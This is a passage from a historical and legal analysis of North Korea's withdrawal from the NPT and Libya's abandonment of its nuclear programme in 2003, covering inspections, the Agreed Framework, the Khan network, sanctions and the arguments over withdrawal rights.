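Satellite pictures showed two likely waste stores at Yongbyon. Blix said the pictures came from a third party, which an account published by the United Nations identifies as the United States. One was a building that two IAEA officials had visited in September 1992. They saw a single storey holding military equipment, but pictures taken during construction showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. The other was an outdoor site laid out much like the waste store at Tuwaitha. During 1992 somebody had covered it with earth, erased the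 road to it and planted trees and shrubs.

### The notice of March 1993

The IAEA first asked for an informal visit, which it thought would embarrass the North Koreans less. After two months without a positive answer, Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, the first the Agency had sought at an undeclared site. The government refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work. It also objected to the Agency's use of a third party's intelligence, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

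North Korea had some reason to object to the use of intelligence, since the pictures came from the United States, with which it had never signed a peace treaty. But inspectors had already found that samples from North Korea's own plant did not match its declaration. They used the pictures only to decide where to look for an explanation. Blix also offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, as long as the inspectors could take their samples.

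On 25 February the Board called access to the two sites "essential and urgent". North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors during Team Spirit, a joint exercise by American and South Korean forces. Two days later it gave notice that it was withdrawing from the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, adding that the Agency could not verify that the country had kept its nuclear material out of weapons.

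The Council responded on 11 May with Resolution 825, which passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its safeguards agreement, but set no penalty for refusing. *NPT Withdrawal*, by the former US arms control officials George Bunn and John Rhinelander, reports that most members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no weapons, but China would not agree.

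The United States negotiated with North Korea, as China had wanted. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, American and North Korean diplomats issued a joint statement. The United States offered assurances against the threat or use of force, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it thought necessary.

### The freeze of 1994

The two sides understood the suspension differently. According to a contemporary account by WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, North Korea claimed that it had in effect left the treaty and was suspending the consequences only while it talked to the United States. The IAEA considered the safeguards agreement fully in force and refused to link its inspections to progress in political talks. North Korea let inspectors do little more than maintain their cameras and seals. Blix reported in December 1993 that such limited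 checks no longer gave any meaningful assurance.

The last good evidence about the missing plutonium was in the reactor. The rods would show up to eight years of use if they were the original fuel, or about five if the operators had replaced the core in 1989. Rods in the middle of a reactor burn faster than those at the edge, so the inspectors needed to know where each one had been. In May 1994 the operators hurriedly unloaded some 8,000 rods in a way that destroyed the record of their positions. The IAEA's Board cut off most technical aid to North Korea on 10 June, and three days later the country left the agency, though not the NPT.

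American officials were by now preparing for an attack on the reactor and the separation plant. Jimmy Carter, the former president, flew to Pyongyang that month and reported that Kim Il Sung, the country's founder and ruler, would negotiate. North Korea had suspended its withdrawal notice a year earlier, although Bunn and Rhinelander credit Carter's visit with that as well. The visit led to the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed on 21 October 1994.

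North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle the 5-megawatt reactor, the two unfinished reactors, the fuel factory and the Radiochemical Laboratory. It would store the 8,000 rods under seal, remain in the NPT, and let IAEA inspectors live at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. In return, the United States would arrange for North Korea to receive two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003. They would have a combined output of about 2,000 megawatts and be of a type less suited to making bomb material. Until they were running, the United States would send 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. It also promised to move towards normal relations and to give formal assurances that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

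North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its old plutonium until the new reactors were well advanced, but it had to do so before their key nuclear parts were delivered.

The freeze held for eight years. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon throughout, and the North Koreans separated no plutonium there. If the small reactor had run steadily, it could have made up to eight bombs' worth of plutonium in that time, and the 8,000 rods already held another 25 to 30 kilograms, or at least three significant quantities. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which would have had fifty times the capacity of the small one.

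Neither government did all that it had promised. Washington and its allies set up a consortium to build the reactors, but it poured the first concrete only in August 2002 and did not expect to deliver the first key components until mid-2005. Oil shipments often came late. The United States lifted some trade sanctions in 2000 but never opened an office in Pyongyang. In 2002 North Korea complained that an American review of nuclear strategy, which listed it as a possible target, broke the promised assurance.

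North Korea gave the IAEA nothing on the 1992 discrepancy in 17 rounds of technical talks. In 2000 the Agency had estimated that it would need three to four years to check the original declaration. To finish before the reactor components were due in mid-2005, it had to start by mid-2002, but North Korea would not even discuss a schedule.

### The uranium dispute

In October 2002 US Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly went to Pyongyang and accused the government of secretly enriching uranium. On 16 October Washington announced that the North Koreans had admitted it. They later denied admitting it, and no agreed record of the conversation exists.

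Uranium enrichment breached North Korea's commitments whether or not anybody had admitted to it. The Agreed Framework froze only the plutonium plants, but it required North Korea to carry out its 1992 joint declaration with South Korea, in which both countries gave up enrichment. A hidden enrichment plant would also violate North Korea's safeguards agreement.

It is harder to establish how far the enrichment programme had got by 2002. North Korea had bought centrifuge technology from the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, whose network also supplied Libya. In November 2002 the CIA estimated that a plant able to produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year could be running by the middle of the decade. By 2007 American intelligence officials were less sure of this. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. This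 settled that it could enrich uranium, but not what it had possessed in 2002.

The consortium stopped supplying oil in December 2002. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze, citing the loss of the oil. Ten days later its technicians began to cut seals and disable cameras at Yongbyon, and on 27 December the government ordered the inspectors out. North Korea was still a member of the treaty at the time, under any interpretation.

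### Leaving on one day's notice

On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal from the NPT", according to the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*, but said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons. Its letter to the other members said the withdrawal would take effect on 11 January. It saw no need to give a new three months' notice because nearly all of its earlier notice period had already run.

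North Korea's withdrawal notice of 12 March 1993 would have taken effect on 12 June. North Korea suspended it on 11 June, after 91 of the 92 days, so by its own count one day remained. Some lawyers put the figures at 89 days out of 90, but Article X sets the period at three months. A strict count of 90 days would have ended on 10 June 1993, the day before the suspension, so North Korea would already have left the treaty. If it needed to give fresh notice in 2003, its membership ended on 10 April, so the dispute over timing concerns the 89 days from 11 January to 10 April 2003.

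North Korea relied on the wording of the 1993 joint statement. In its own paraphrase, it had suspended the withdrawal for "as long as it deemed necessary", and the United States had agreed to the arrangement. On this view, the notice still counted while it was suspended, and nothing in Article X forbids a state to suspend its notice.

Nothing in Article X allows a state to suspend its notice of withdrawal and resume it later. The general law of treaties lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but has no rule on storing one for later use. ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix at the IAEA, said on the day of the announcement that a withdrawal takes three months. His argument is much the stronger, because the notice period exists to give other governments time to react, and a state that could suspend its notice on the last day could afterwards leave overnight whenever it liked. The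 dispute had practical consequences. The Board found North Korea in further non-compliance on 12 February 2003, within the disputed 89 days, and it had an agreement to enforce only if the country was still a member.

Lawyers also argue about North Korea's reasons. Its 1993 notice cited the Team Spirit exercise and the partiality of the IAEA's inspectors. According to Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, a former Soviet negotiator, in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), neither was an "extraordinary event" related to the subject of the treaty. The allies had held such exercises many times, and the United States had already removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea.

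In the 2003 letter North Korea added that President George W. Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and was making it a target for pre-emptive attack. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that these reasons don't count, because a notice based on them would have needed its own three months. But they concede that far more than three months had passed by the time they wrote. If the 2003 letter was a new notice, its reasons were new too, and a fear of pre-emptive attack by a nuclear power is closer to the treaty's subject than an annual exercise was. North Korea's withdrawal would then have been valid from 10 April 2003, unless someone other than the departing state may judge its reasons.

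The main question is whether anyone may challenge a state's withdrawal from the treaty. Bunn and Timerbaev think that the Security Council and the other members can. They point to the drafting of the withdrawal clause, which the Americans and Soviets adapted from the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, adding duties to notify the Council and to state the reasons for leaving. Brazil protested that these additions would restrict the right to withdraw, and the Soviet delegate replied that the treaty was closely connected to the Council's responsibility for peace. On this basis, Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) argue in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* that the Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it.

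The same history also contains evidence for treating withdrawal as a sovereign right. In 1963 the British and American draft of the Partial Test Ban Treaty listed acceptable reasons for leaving and provided for a conference of members to assess them. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, insisted that withdrawal was a matter of national sovereignty, and the negotiators dropped both provisions. The NPT's negotiators later borrowed the withdrawal clause without restoring the conference. At the 2005 review conference the United States spoke of a "sovereign right" to withdraw, which Bunn and Timerbaev regard as a reversal of its position in the 1960s.

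The Security Council can certainly act against a withdrawal that threatens peace, but its power to do so comes from the UN Charter. It would have had the same power if North Korea's reasons for withdrawing had been excellent, or if the country had never joined the treaty. Neither the treaty's text nor its history gives anyone the power to declare a withdrawal invalid.

The treaty's depositaries, the United States, Russia and Britain, keep its records and circulate its notices. They have never ruled on North Korea's status, mainly because doing so is not part of their role. Under the general law of treaties, a depositary refers any dispute over a notice to the members.

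The three governments had little political reason to volunteer a ruling on whether North Korea had left the treaty. Ruling that it had would have meant accepting the exit of a state in open breach, while ruling that it had not would have committed them to obligations that nobody was enforcing. At the members' meeting in Geneva in the spring of 2003, the chairman avoided a debate by keeping North Korea's nameplate himself, and later chairs did the same. The UN still counts the country as a party to the treaty, although du Preez and Potter described 10 April 2003 as the generally accepted date of its departure.

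### The Security Council and the bomb

The IAEA Board referred North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, two months before the withdrawal took effect. China and Russia objected to the Council's involvement, and on 8 April China blocked a statement criticising North Korea. The Council met behind closed doors on 9 April, the day before the withdrawal. Its president then told reporters that members were concerned and would follow developments. The United States had helped arrange the meeting but did not press for action. It was three weeks into its invasion of Iraq, and North Korea had threatened to treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

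For more than three years after that the Council adopted nothing on North Korea. China instead hosted talks with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. In September 2005 the six governments agreed on a statement in which North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the NPT. The agreement soon broke down over which side should move first and over American measures against a bank in Macau that held North Korean money.

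North Korea test-fired missiles in July 2006, and the UN Security Council then unanimously told other states to stop trading with it in missile goods. When it announced a nuclear test on 3 October, the Council warned it not to go ahead. On 9 October North Korea exploded a plutonium device with a yield of less than a kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's.

The Council imposed its first binding sanctions within a week of the first test. In Resolution 1718 it demanded that North Korea retract its "announcement of withdrawal" and return to the NPT, without settling whether the country had actually withdrawn. It also ordered North Korea to act in line with the treaty's obligations. The Council could have made both demands in 2003, before North Korea had a bomb. North Korea has tested five more devices since, and the largest, in 2017, was probably more than a hundred times as powerful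 as the first. The Council tightened sanctions after each test.

| Test | Security Council resolution | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718 | Bans on trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874 | Wider arms embargo; a panel of experts to monitor sanctions |
| 12 February 2013 | 2094 | Curbs on bank transfers and bulk cash |
| 6 January 2016 | 2270 | Inspection of all cargo; limits on coal and iron exports |
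| 9 September 2016 | 2321 | A cap on coal exports |
| 3 September 2017 | 2375 | A ban on textile exports; a cap on sales of refined oil |

The sanctions became severe only after North Korea had the nuclear weapons they were meant to prevent, and their enforcement has since weakened. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel monitoring the sanctions in 2024, and North Korea has supplied Russia with troops and weapons for its war in Ukraine, according to Anews' *North Korea's Kim calls for further expansion of nuclear programme* (2026).

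Estimates of the arsenal differ by a factor of two. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough fissile material for at least 90. SIPRI's warhead estimate had risen by 10 in a year and by 30 since 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). In August South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that the North had 80 to 120 nuclear weapons, shortly after President Trump put the number at 57, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026).

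The gap between SIPRI's and Ahn's estimates may come partly from what each counts, since SIPRI's figure for available material falls inside Ahn's range. The press often cites the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of 60 as independent confirmation of SIPRI's, but Kristensen and Korda work on both. No inspector has been in North Korea since 2009, so the IAEA monitors Yongbyon largely by satellite. In November 2026 it reported that the site was still growing.

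### Making withdrawal costlier

After 2003, several governments and experts proposed consequences for the next state to leave the treaty. Germany proposed in 2004 that a member in breach of the treaty should not be able to withdraw under Article X. France wanted a departing state to stop using the nuclear equipment and material it had acquired as a member and return them to their suppliers. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General recommended that any notice of withdrawal should trigger an immediate inspection. Experts convened by Stanford and Princeton universities suggested that everything a state possessed on the day it left should stay under safeguards permanently, with escalating penalties if it refused.

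Bunn and Rhinelander asked the 2005 review conference to put several of these ideas to the Security Council. They wanted the Council to announce in advance that it would examine every withdrawal. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, argued for a binding Council resolution that named no country. Under it, if the IAEA's Board had found a state in breach and the state then gave notice of withdrawal, the withdrawal would automatically count as a threat to peace, and the state's plants would fall under safeguards that continue after it leaves the treaty. He reasoned that the permanent members could agree on a general rule more easily than on punishing a friendly state.

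The French rule would have recovered very little from North Korea, as Bunn and Rhinelander admit. The reactor at Yongbyon copied a British one whose design was public, its uranium probably came from North Korean mines, and Soviet help had begun decades before North Korea joined the treaty. A broader rule covering everything in the country would have included the reactor, the 8,000 rods and the separation plant. But North Korea had already expelled the inspectors, so the Council would still have had to enforce the rule, and any permanent member could have vetoed enforcement. These rules would do more against a country that depends on foreign fuel and trade.

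None of the proposals has become binding. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment to the treaty, and an amendment binds only the members that ratify it. Review conferences work by consensus, so a member thinking of leaving can block any text meant to make leaving harder. Many non-nuclear-weapon states also resist new duties while the five keep their arsenals, and it did not help the reformers that the United States spoke of a sovereign right to withdraw in 2005.

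The closest thing to an adopted reform is Security Council Resolution 1887 of 2009. In it, the Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member, and encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back what they had sold. The resolution contains no automatic penalty, and a permanent member can still veto any Council action. The 2010 review conference only recorded that many members held similar views.

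The United Nations still listed measures on withdrawal among the matters for the treaty's 2026 review conference. The conference president produced four drafts of a final document without reaching consensus, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* reported that the last draft no longer mentioned North Korea. The text failed because of a dispute over Iran, not over withdrawal. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cited diplomats who said the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran that Iran would not accept. The conference was the third review conference in a row to fail.

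### Would a better deal have kept North Korea in?

Defenders of the Agreed Framework argue that it worked until Washington let it collapse. The plutonium plants stood idle for eight years, and North Korea twice backed away from confrontation, in 1993 and 1994, when the United States agreed to talk. The promised reactors were years late. When the uranium dispute began, the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, which gave North Korea an occasion to end the freeze. By its own account, North Korea had extracted the plutonium from the stored rods by mid-2003, and it used plutonium in its first test. On this view, Washington gave up a working control on existing bomb material to punish a uranium programme that was years from producing any.

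The Bush administration thought that continued aid would reward cheating. On the day of the withdrawal, its spokesman, Ari Fleischer, summed up North Korea's method as "the worse they act, the more they get". This view had some basis. North Korea was buying enrichment technology by the late 1990s, while it was receiving oil and inspectors were at Yongbyon. Delays in building the reactors cannot explain its failure to account for its earlier plutonium, because it had refused the relevant inspections in 1993, before anybody had promised it a reactor.

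How to interpret the case depends on what North Korea wanted, and du Preez and Potter set out two possibilities in April 2003. It may have been using the threat of a bomb to win recognition, money and a promise that the United States would not attack. Or Kim Jong Il, who had succeeded his father in 1994, may have concluded that only nuclear weapons would deter such an attack, in which case no offer would have been enough. The uranium programme is consistent with both, because even a government that is bargaining has reason to keep a weapons option in reserve if it doubts American promises.

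If the Agreed Framework had been carried out more faithfully, it would probably have kept the plutonium plants shut for longer and North Korea formally in the treaty. This would have been valuable, because North Korea obtained bomb material quickly once the freeze ended. There is much less reason to think that North Korea would have complied honestly with the treaty. Any improved agreement would still have required the government to account for the plutonium in dispute since 1992 and open its hidden sites, which it refused to do before, during and after the Agreed Framework.

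North Korea's offer to trade its arsenal for recognition or relief from sanctions appears to have lapsed. In 2022 it passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible, and in 2023 it wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution, according to the Slovak news site 24hod.sk's *Kim chce rozšíriť možnosti použitia jadrových zbraní* (2026). Talks with Washington have been stalled since Trump and Kim Jong Un, the present ruler, failed to reach an agreement in Hanoi in 2019. Lim Eul-chul, a South Korean specialist quoted by the site, thinks that North Korea has now formally given up that offer and that any new talks would deal only with arms control and managing nuclear threats.

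## Libya: a secret programme given up in 2003

In March 2003, two months after North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT, British intelligence received a message from Musa Kusa, the head of Libya's foreign intelligence service, and Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the country's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. They wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons programmes. On 19 December Libya announced it would give those programmes up. Of the four defectors, only Libya handed over its nuclear programme by agreement. The message arrived just as the war in Iraq was beginning, and both supporters and critics of that war have cited Libya as evidence for their case.

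### Money without scientists

Gaddafi took power in 1969 and began looking for a bomb the next year. His envoys tried to buy one from China in 1970, from Pakistan in 1977 and from India in 1978, according to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on how outside governments pressed Libya to disarm. All three refused. He also put $100–500 million into Pakistan's programme during the 1970s, and seems to have received only training for some Libyan staff in return.

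Libya ratified the NPT in 1975 because the Soviet Union required it to join before selling it a research reactor. The Soviet Union made the same demand of North Korea ten years later. Soviet engineers built the Libyan reactor at Tajura, near Tripoli, and the IAEA put it under safeguards. Between 1984 and 1990 Libyan scientists secretly irradiated several dozen small pieces of uranium there and separated a tiny amount of plutonium.

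Libya's main effort, uranium enrichment, went badly. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which sums up almost five years of investigation, describes purchases that Libya could not use. Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981, in principle enough for around 300 significant quantities. But centrifuges need uranium hexafluoride gas, and Libya never had a plant that could make it. In 1986 it bought a portable modular conversion plant from a Japanese company. The parts came without assembly instructions, Libyan staff did not assemble them until 1998, and the plant was designed to stop one chemical step short of the gas. A foreign centrifuge expert worked in Libya for about ten years and left in 1992 without having produced a working machine.

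### Khan's network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and suppliers' names home and ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, which bought many of its parts in Europe. He later used the same contacts to sell the technology. Pakistan's government says he acted without its knowledge, but many outside specialists doubt this.

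Khan first offered Libya centrifuges in January 1984. The Libyan official who met him thought Libya lacked the people and industry to use them, and declined. In 1991 Khan and the Libyans reached a deal for centrifuges of an old European design, which the IAEA calls the L-1, but UN sanctions disrupted the deal the following year. Much of the equipment Libya had ordered was stored in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw it and took some. Khan's third known customer was North Korea. Pervez Musharraf, who was Pakistan's president when the network collapsed, later wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges.

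Libya went back to Khan in 1995. Two years later it received 20 complete L-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In 2000 it received two samples of a better model, the L-2, and ordered 5,000, later raising the order to 10,000. These centrifuges and their supporting equipment were to form a complete enrichment plant, which the Libyans would assemble. *They Will Laugh at Us* puts the price at $100–200 million. If the plant had worked as designed, it could have made enough highly enriched uranium each year for several bombs.

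Export controls could not easily stop a sale like this. Governments license exports based on the declared goods and destination, and Khan's middlemen hid what the goods were and where they were going. They ordered the plant's components from separate firms, many of which made parts that looked like ordinary precision engineering. The IAEA traced the suppliers and shippers to 13 countries, among them Germany, Switzerland, Turkey, South Africa, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Hart and Kile record in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that most of the L-2 parts came from a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, under a contract arranged by a Sri Lankan associate of Khan. The company said it did not know what the parts were for. The goods then went through Dubai, where the network could relabel them and send them on.

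The NPT did not directly cover this trade, because Pakistan had never joined and the treaty binds governments, while many of the sellers were private businessmen. After the network was exposed, the Security Council tried to address this with Resolution 1540 of April 2004, which requires every state to outlaw such dealings by private parties and to enforce export controls.

Libya got very little working equipment for its money. It tested a single L-1 centrifuge successfully in October 2000 and began building three linked groups of 9, 19 and 64 centrifuges. It had finished none of them by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for fear of discovery. Parts for the L-2s arrived in bulk from December 2002, but without the rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders that are the hardest part of a centrifuge to make. The network also delivered about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, containing some 1.35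 tonnes of uranium, well short of what an efficient plant would need for one significant quantity.

Libya's most alarming purchase was a set of drawings and notes for a nuclear weapon, which it received in late 2001 or early 2002. According to press reports that Hart and Kile cite, the design was for an implosion bomb, compact enough for a missile, that China had tested in 1966 and later passed to Pakistan. Libya told the IAEA that it had nobody competent to judge the papers, and inspectors found no sign that anyone had worked on them. They also found that members of the network held more recent weapons documents, many of them in electronic form, and nobody can be sure who else has copies.

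### The secret talks

*Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews with nine former American, British and IAEA officials. Tobey served on George W. Bush's National Security Council staff, so his account mostly shows the Western side.

Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, agreed in late March to find out whether the Libyans were serious. They gave the task to Stephen Kappes of the CIA and a British colleague. The White House kept the talks secret from most senior officials, and the British wanted John Bolton, the State Department's hard-line arms control chief, excluded.

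The first three meetings, between April and August, achieved little. Kusa conceded that Libya had violated nearly every arms control treaty it had signed, and suggested it would eliminate its programmes. But he wanted a sign of good faith first and did not mention verification. Kappes replied that the United States would give nothing until it could check. In early September Gaddafi received the two officers in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. He shouted at them for nearly fifteen minutes, then calmed down and said he wanted to "clean the file". He lost his temper again when they mentioned inspections, though he thought "visits" might be possible.

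Meanwhile, Western intelligence agencies had been tracking the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying cargo from Khan's network to Libya. On 3 October 2003, with German and Italian consent, it docked at Taranto in southern Italy. There the authorities removed five large containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts, listed in the ship's papers as used machine parts. A British officer confronted the Libyans with the evidence on 7 October. They said the people who had ordered the shipment knew nothing of the talks, but they agreed to admit a team of British and American experts, who arrived on 19 October.

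Even then the Libyans held back, especially about the nuclear programme, so the experts packed their bags and threatened to leave. In November Kappes and his colleague showed the Libyans further evidence, including a recording of Khan. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, Libya finally admitted to a nuclear weapons programme and produced the bomb design.

The remaining dispute was over the wording of a public statement. At a meeting in London on 16 December, the Libyans proposed a draft that did not mention any banned weapons or programmes. They gave way after six hours. Blair telephoned Gaddafi on 18 December and promised that London and Washington would respond warmly to a clear declaration. Libya's foreign minister read one out the next day, and Gaddafi endorsed it.

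American officials credited the seizure to the Proliferation Security Initiative, which Bush had launched in 2003 for countries to cooperate in stopping illicit cargoes. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, wrote that the initiative had almost nothing to do with the operation. Tobey thinks the agencies would almost certainly have stopped the ship anyway, but that the initiative made it easier because Germany and Italy had joined. The operation depended on knowing which ship to stop, and the CIA had spent years penetrating the network to learn that.

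### A breach reported "for information purposes only"

Removing the equipment took about three months. In January 2004 an American transport plane flew out the uranium hexafluoride, key centrifuge parts and missile guidance sets. The remaining centrifuge components and the conversion plant followed by ship in March. Russia took back 13 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 80%. The weapon documents went to the United States under IAEA seal, after a dispute between the Agency and the two governments over who should handle them. Donald Mahley, who led the American removal team, found the work very different from the inspections in Iraq, because Gaddafi's order to cooperate had reached officials at every level and they usually took his team straight to whatever it asked to see.

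Libya had confessed, so its breach was not in doubt. It had failed to declare imports of uranium, conversion experiments, separated plutonium and a centrifuge facility, and the IAEA's Statute required the Agency's Board to refer the case to the Security Council. On 10 March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance and commended it for correcting its breaches. The Board asked its Director General to report the matter "for information purposes only", which followed the rule on referral while making clear that it did not want Libya punished. Annan (2004) passed the resolution to the Security Council in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*. The UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2004) took note of the resolution and imposed no penalty. It was sensible to treat confession more gently than concealment, since a state that expects the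 same penalty for both has no reason to confess.

Libya's confession was nonetheless incomplete. Its first timeline for the IAEA dated the start of its centrifuge purchases to 1995 and left out its earlier contacts with Khan. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Libya supplied the details only after the Agency heard of those contacts from members of the network in 2007. The Agency's 2008 report calls many Libyan statements "not inconsistent" with its findings, meaning that the Agency had too little information to confirm them and no credible evidence against them. It also could not establish the origin of the two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride. American agencies had suggested North Korea, while other experts thought the test results pointed equally to Pakistan. But the Agency no longer regarded any of the reported issues as outstanding.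 Libya's chemical disarmament was less complete. In 2011 the government that replaced Gaddafi's found several hundred undeclared shells and bombs filled with mustard agent.

### Why Gaddafi gave it up

Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, told American voters in 2004 that Libya had disarmed because it had seen what happened to Iraq. Martin Indyk, who had led talks with Libya under President Clinton, answered that no war had been necessary. Jentleson and Whytock set out these and other claims in *Who "Won" Libya?*. Nearly all came from people with a policy to defend, so the order of events is a better guide to why Libya disarmed.

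| Period | Outside pressure or offer | Libya's nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | American air strikes and wide trade sanctions | Continues, with more secrecy |
| 1992–1997 | UN sanctions over the Lockerbie airliner bombing | Stalls, then restarts with Khan in 1995 |
| 1999 | UN suspends its sanctions; secret talks with the US and Britain begin | Continues |
| 2000–2002 | Talks lapse; after 11 September 2001 they resume, and Bush sends a threat | Orders 10,000 centrifuges; receives a bomb design |
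| March–September 2003 | Invasion of Iraq; new secret talks | Offers to disarm but resists inspection; orders stand |
| October–December 2003 | Seizure of the BBC China; assurances from Bush and Blair | Admits everything important and gives it up |

Libya admitted its programme during the experts' visit, which ended the day before American troops captured Saddam Hussein on 13 December. Cheney's version, in which Gaddafi surrendered within days of the capture, is therefore wrong. *They Will Laugh at Us* finds that seeing Saddam on television made Gaddafi hesitate until Blair telephoned him.

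It is more plausible that the approaching invasion frightened Gaddafi into sending the message in March. But British emissaries had already raised the subject with him in August 2002, according to Miller's *How Gadhafi Lost His Groove*, and Blair had written to him that October. Gaddafi still refused inspections for five months after Baghdad fell in April 2003. Threats could also have the opposite effect. In 2001 Bush told him through Algeria's president that the United States would destroy his weapons if he did not get rid of them, and around the end of that year Libya paid Khan for the enrichment plant. Gaddafi feared that Washington would use a confession as grounds for an attack.

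Sanctions gave Gaddafi a strong reason to want a settlement. In 2003 Libya produced about half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workforce was unemployed. Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* argues that he needed Western contracts and markets more than he needed the weapons. That is probably true, but he had also needed those contracts and markets throughout the 1990s, when he restarted the programme. The UN sanctions concerned the Lockerbie bombing, and the Security Council had suspended them four years before the decision. The American sanctions remained. Washington had kept them tied to the weapons in 1998, when it offered to lift the UN sanctions in return for the Lockerbie suspects. These sanctions could bring Libya into negotiations and keep it there, but they do not explain why it agreed to give up the programme in December 2003.

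The offer of normal relations explains more of the timing. Through the 1980s and most of the 1990s the United States wanted Gaddafi gone, so he had nothing to gain by disarming. Libyan officials told the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer that they had tried to offer up the programme before the 1992 sanctions and got a cool reception. From 1998 Washington dropped regime change as a goal and offered specific relief in return for specific concessions. *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that secrecy, Blair's messages and the exclusion of the hard-liners gradually convinced Gaddafi that the new offer was genuine. Saif al-Islam later said that the quiet handling of the BBC China had persuaded his father that the Americans did not mean to humiliate him. Much of this evidence is what Libyans said afterwards, when they had good reason to deny having been scared, but it fits their behaviour. Jentleson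 and Whytock similarly conclude that pressure worked once the United States combined a credible threat with limited demands and a clear reward.

Technical failure made the programme easier to give up, and Libya's prime minister, Shukri Ghanem, said it was consuming scarce resources and would have been of little military use. But the government had not written it off. In 2003 Libya was still paying for a plant, its leaders believed they were a few years from a bomb, and they haggled over the programme for nine months.

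Sanctions and the offer explain why Libya wanted a deal from about 1999, but not why it stopped trying to keep the programme as well. The best evidence points to the seizure. Within weeks of it, Libya let in the experts after refusing for half a year, and it then admitted more each time the British and Americans showed how much they already knew. The invasion of Iraq probably made Gaddafi more anxious to settle, but it is impossible to say how much, because his supplier was exposed in the same months.

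### The reward and the "Libya lesson"

Libya quickly got much of what it had asked for. During 2004 the United States restored diplomatic relations and lifted its main trade sanctions, and the European Union ended its arms embargo. In 2006 Washington took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Gaddafi still complained in November 2004 that nobody had properly compensated Libya or given it security guarantees, and he warned that other countries would not follow its example. Saif al-Islam, by contrast, said that the United States had offered such guarantees, but Washington never published any.

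In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and the following month his forces advanced on Benghazi, the rebels' main city. The Arab League called for a no-fly zone, and on 17 March the Security Council authorised "all necessary means" to protect civilians. A coalition led by the United States began bombing two days later, and NATO continued the bombing for seven months. Rebels killed Gaddafi on 20 October after an air strike hit his convoy.

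North Korea's foreign ministry said within days of the first strikes on Libya that the 2003 agreement had been a trick to disarm the country before invading it. In the same week Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, said that Gaddafi had packed his nuclear equipment on to a ship and handed it to the West, while Iran had expanded its own. He invited listeners to compare the results. After its fourth nuclear test in January 2016, North Korea's state news agency named Iraq and Libya as governments that had fallen because they gave up their nuclear programmes.

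Defenders of the 2003 agreement reply that an uprising, not disarmament, led to the intervention. The governments that intervened said they were preventing a massacre. *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?* disputes that a massacre was likely, but even if it is right, no government attacked Libya because it had disarmed. Gaddafi probably would not have had a bomb by 2011 even without the agreement. He had no centrifuge rotors, no means of making uranium gas and no weapon designers, and he lost his supplier when Khan was arrested in early 2004. The chemical weapons he still had did not deter the intervention.

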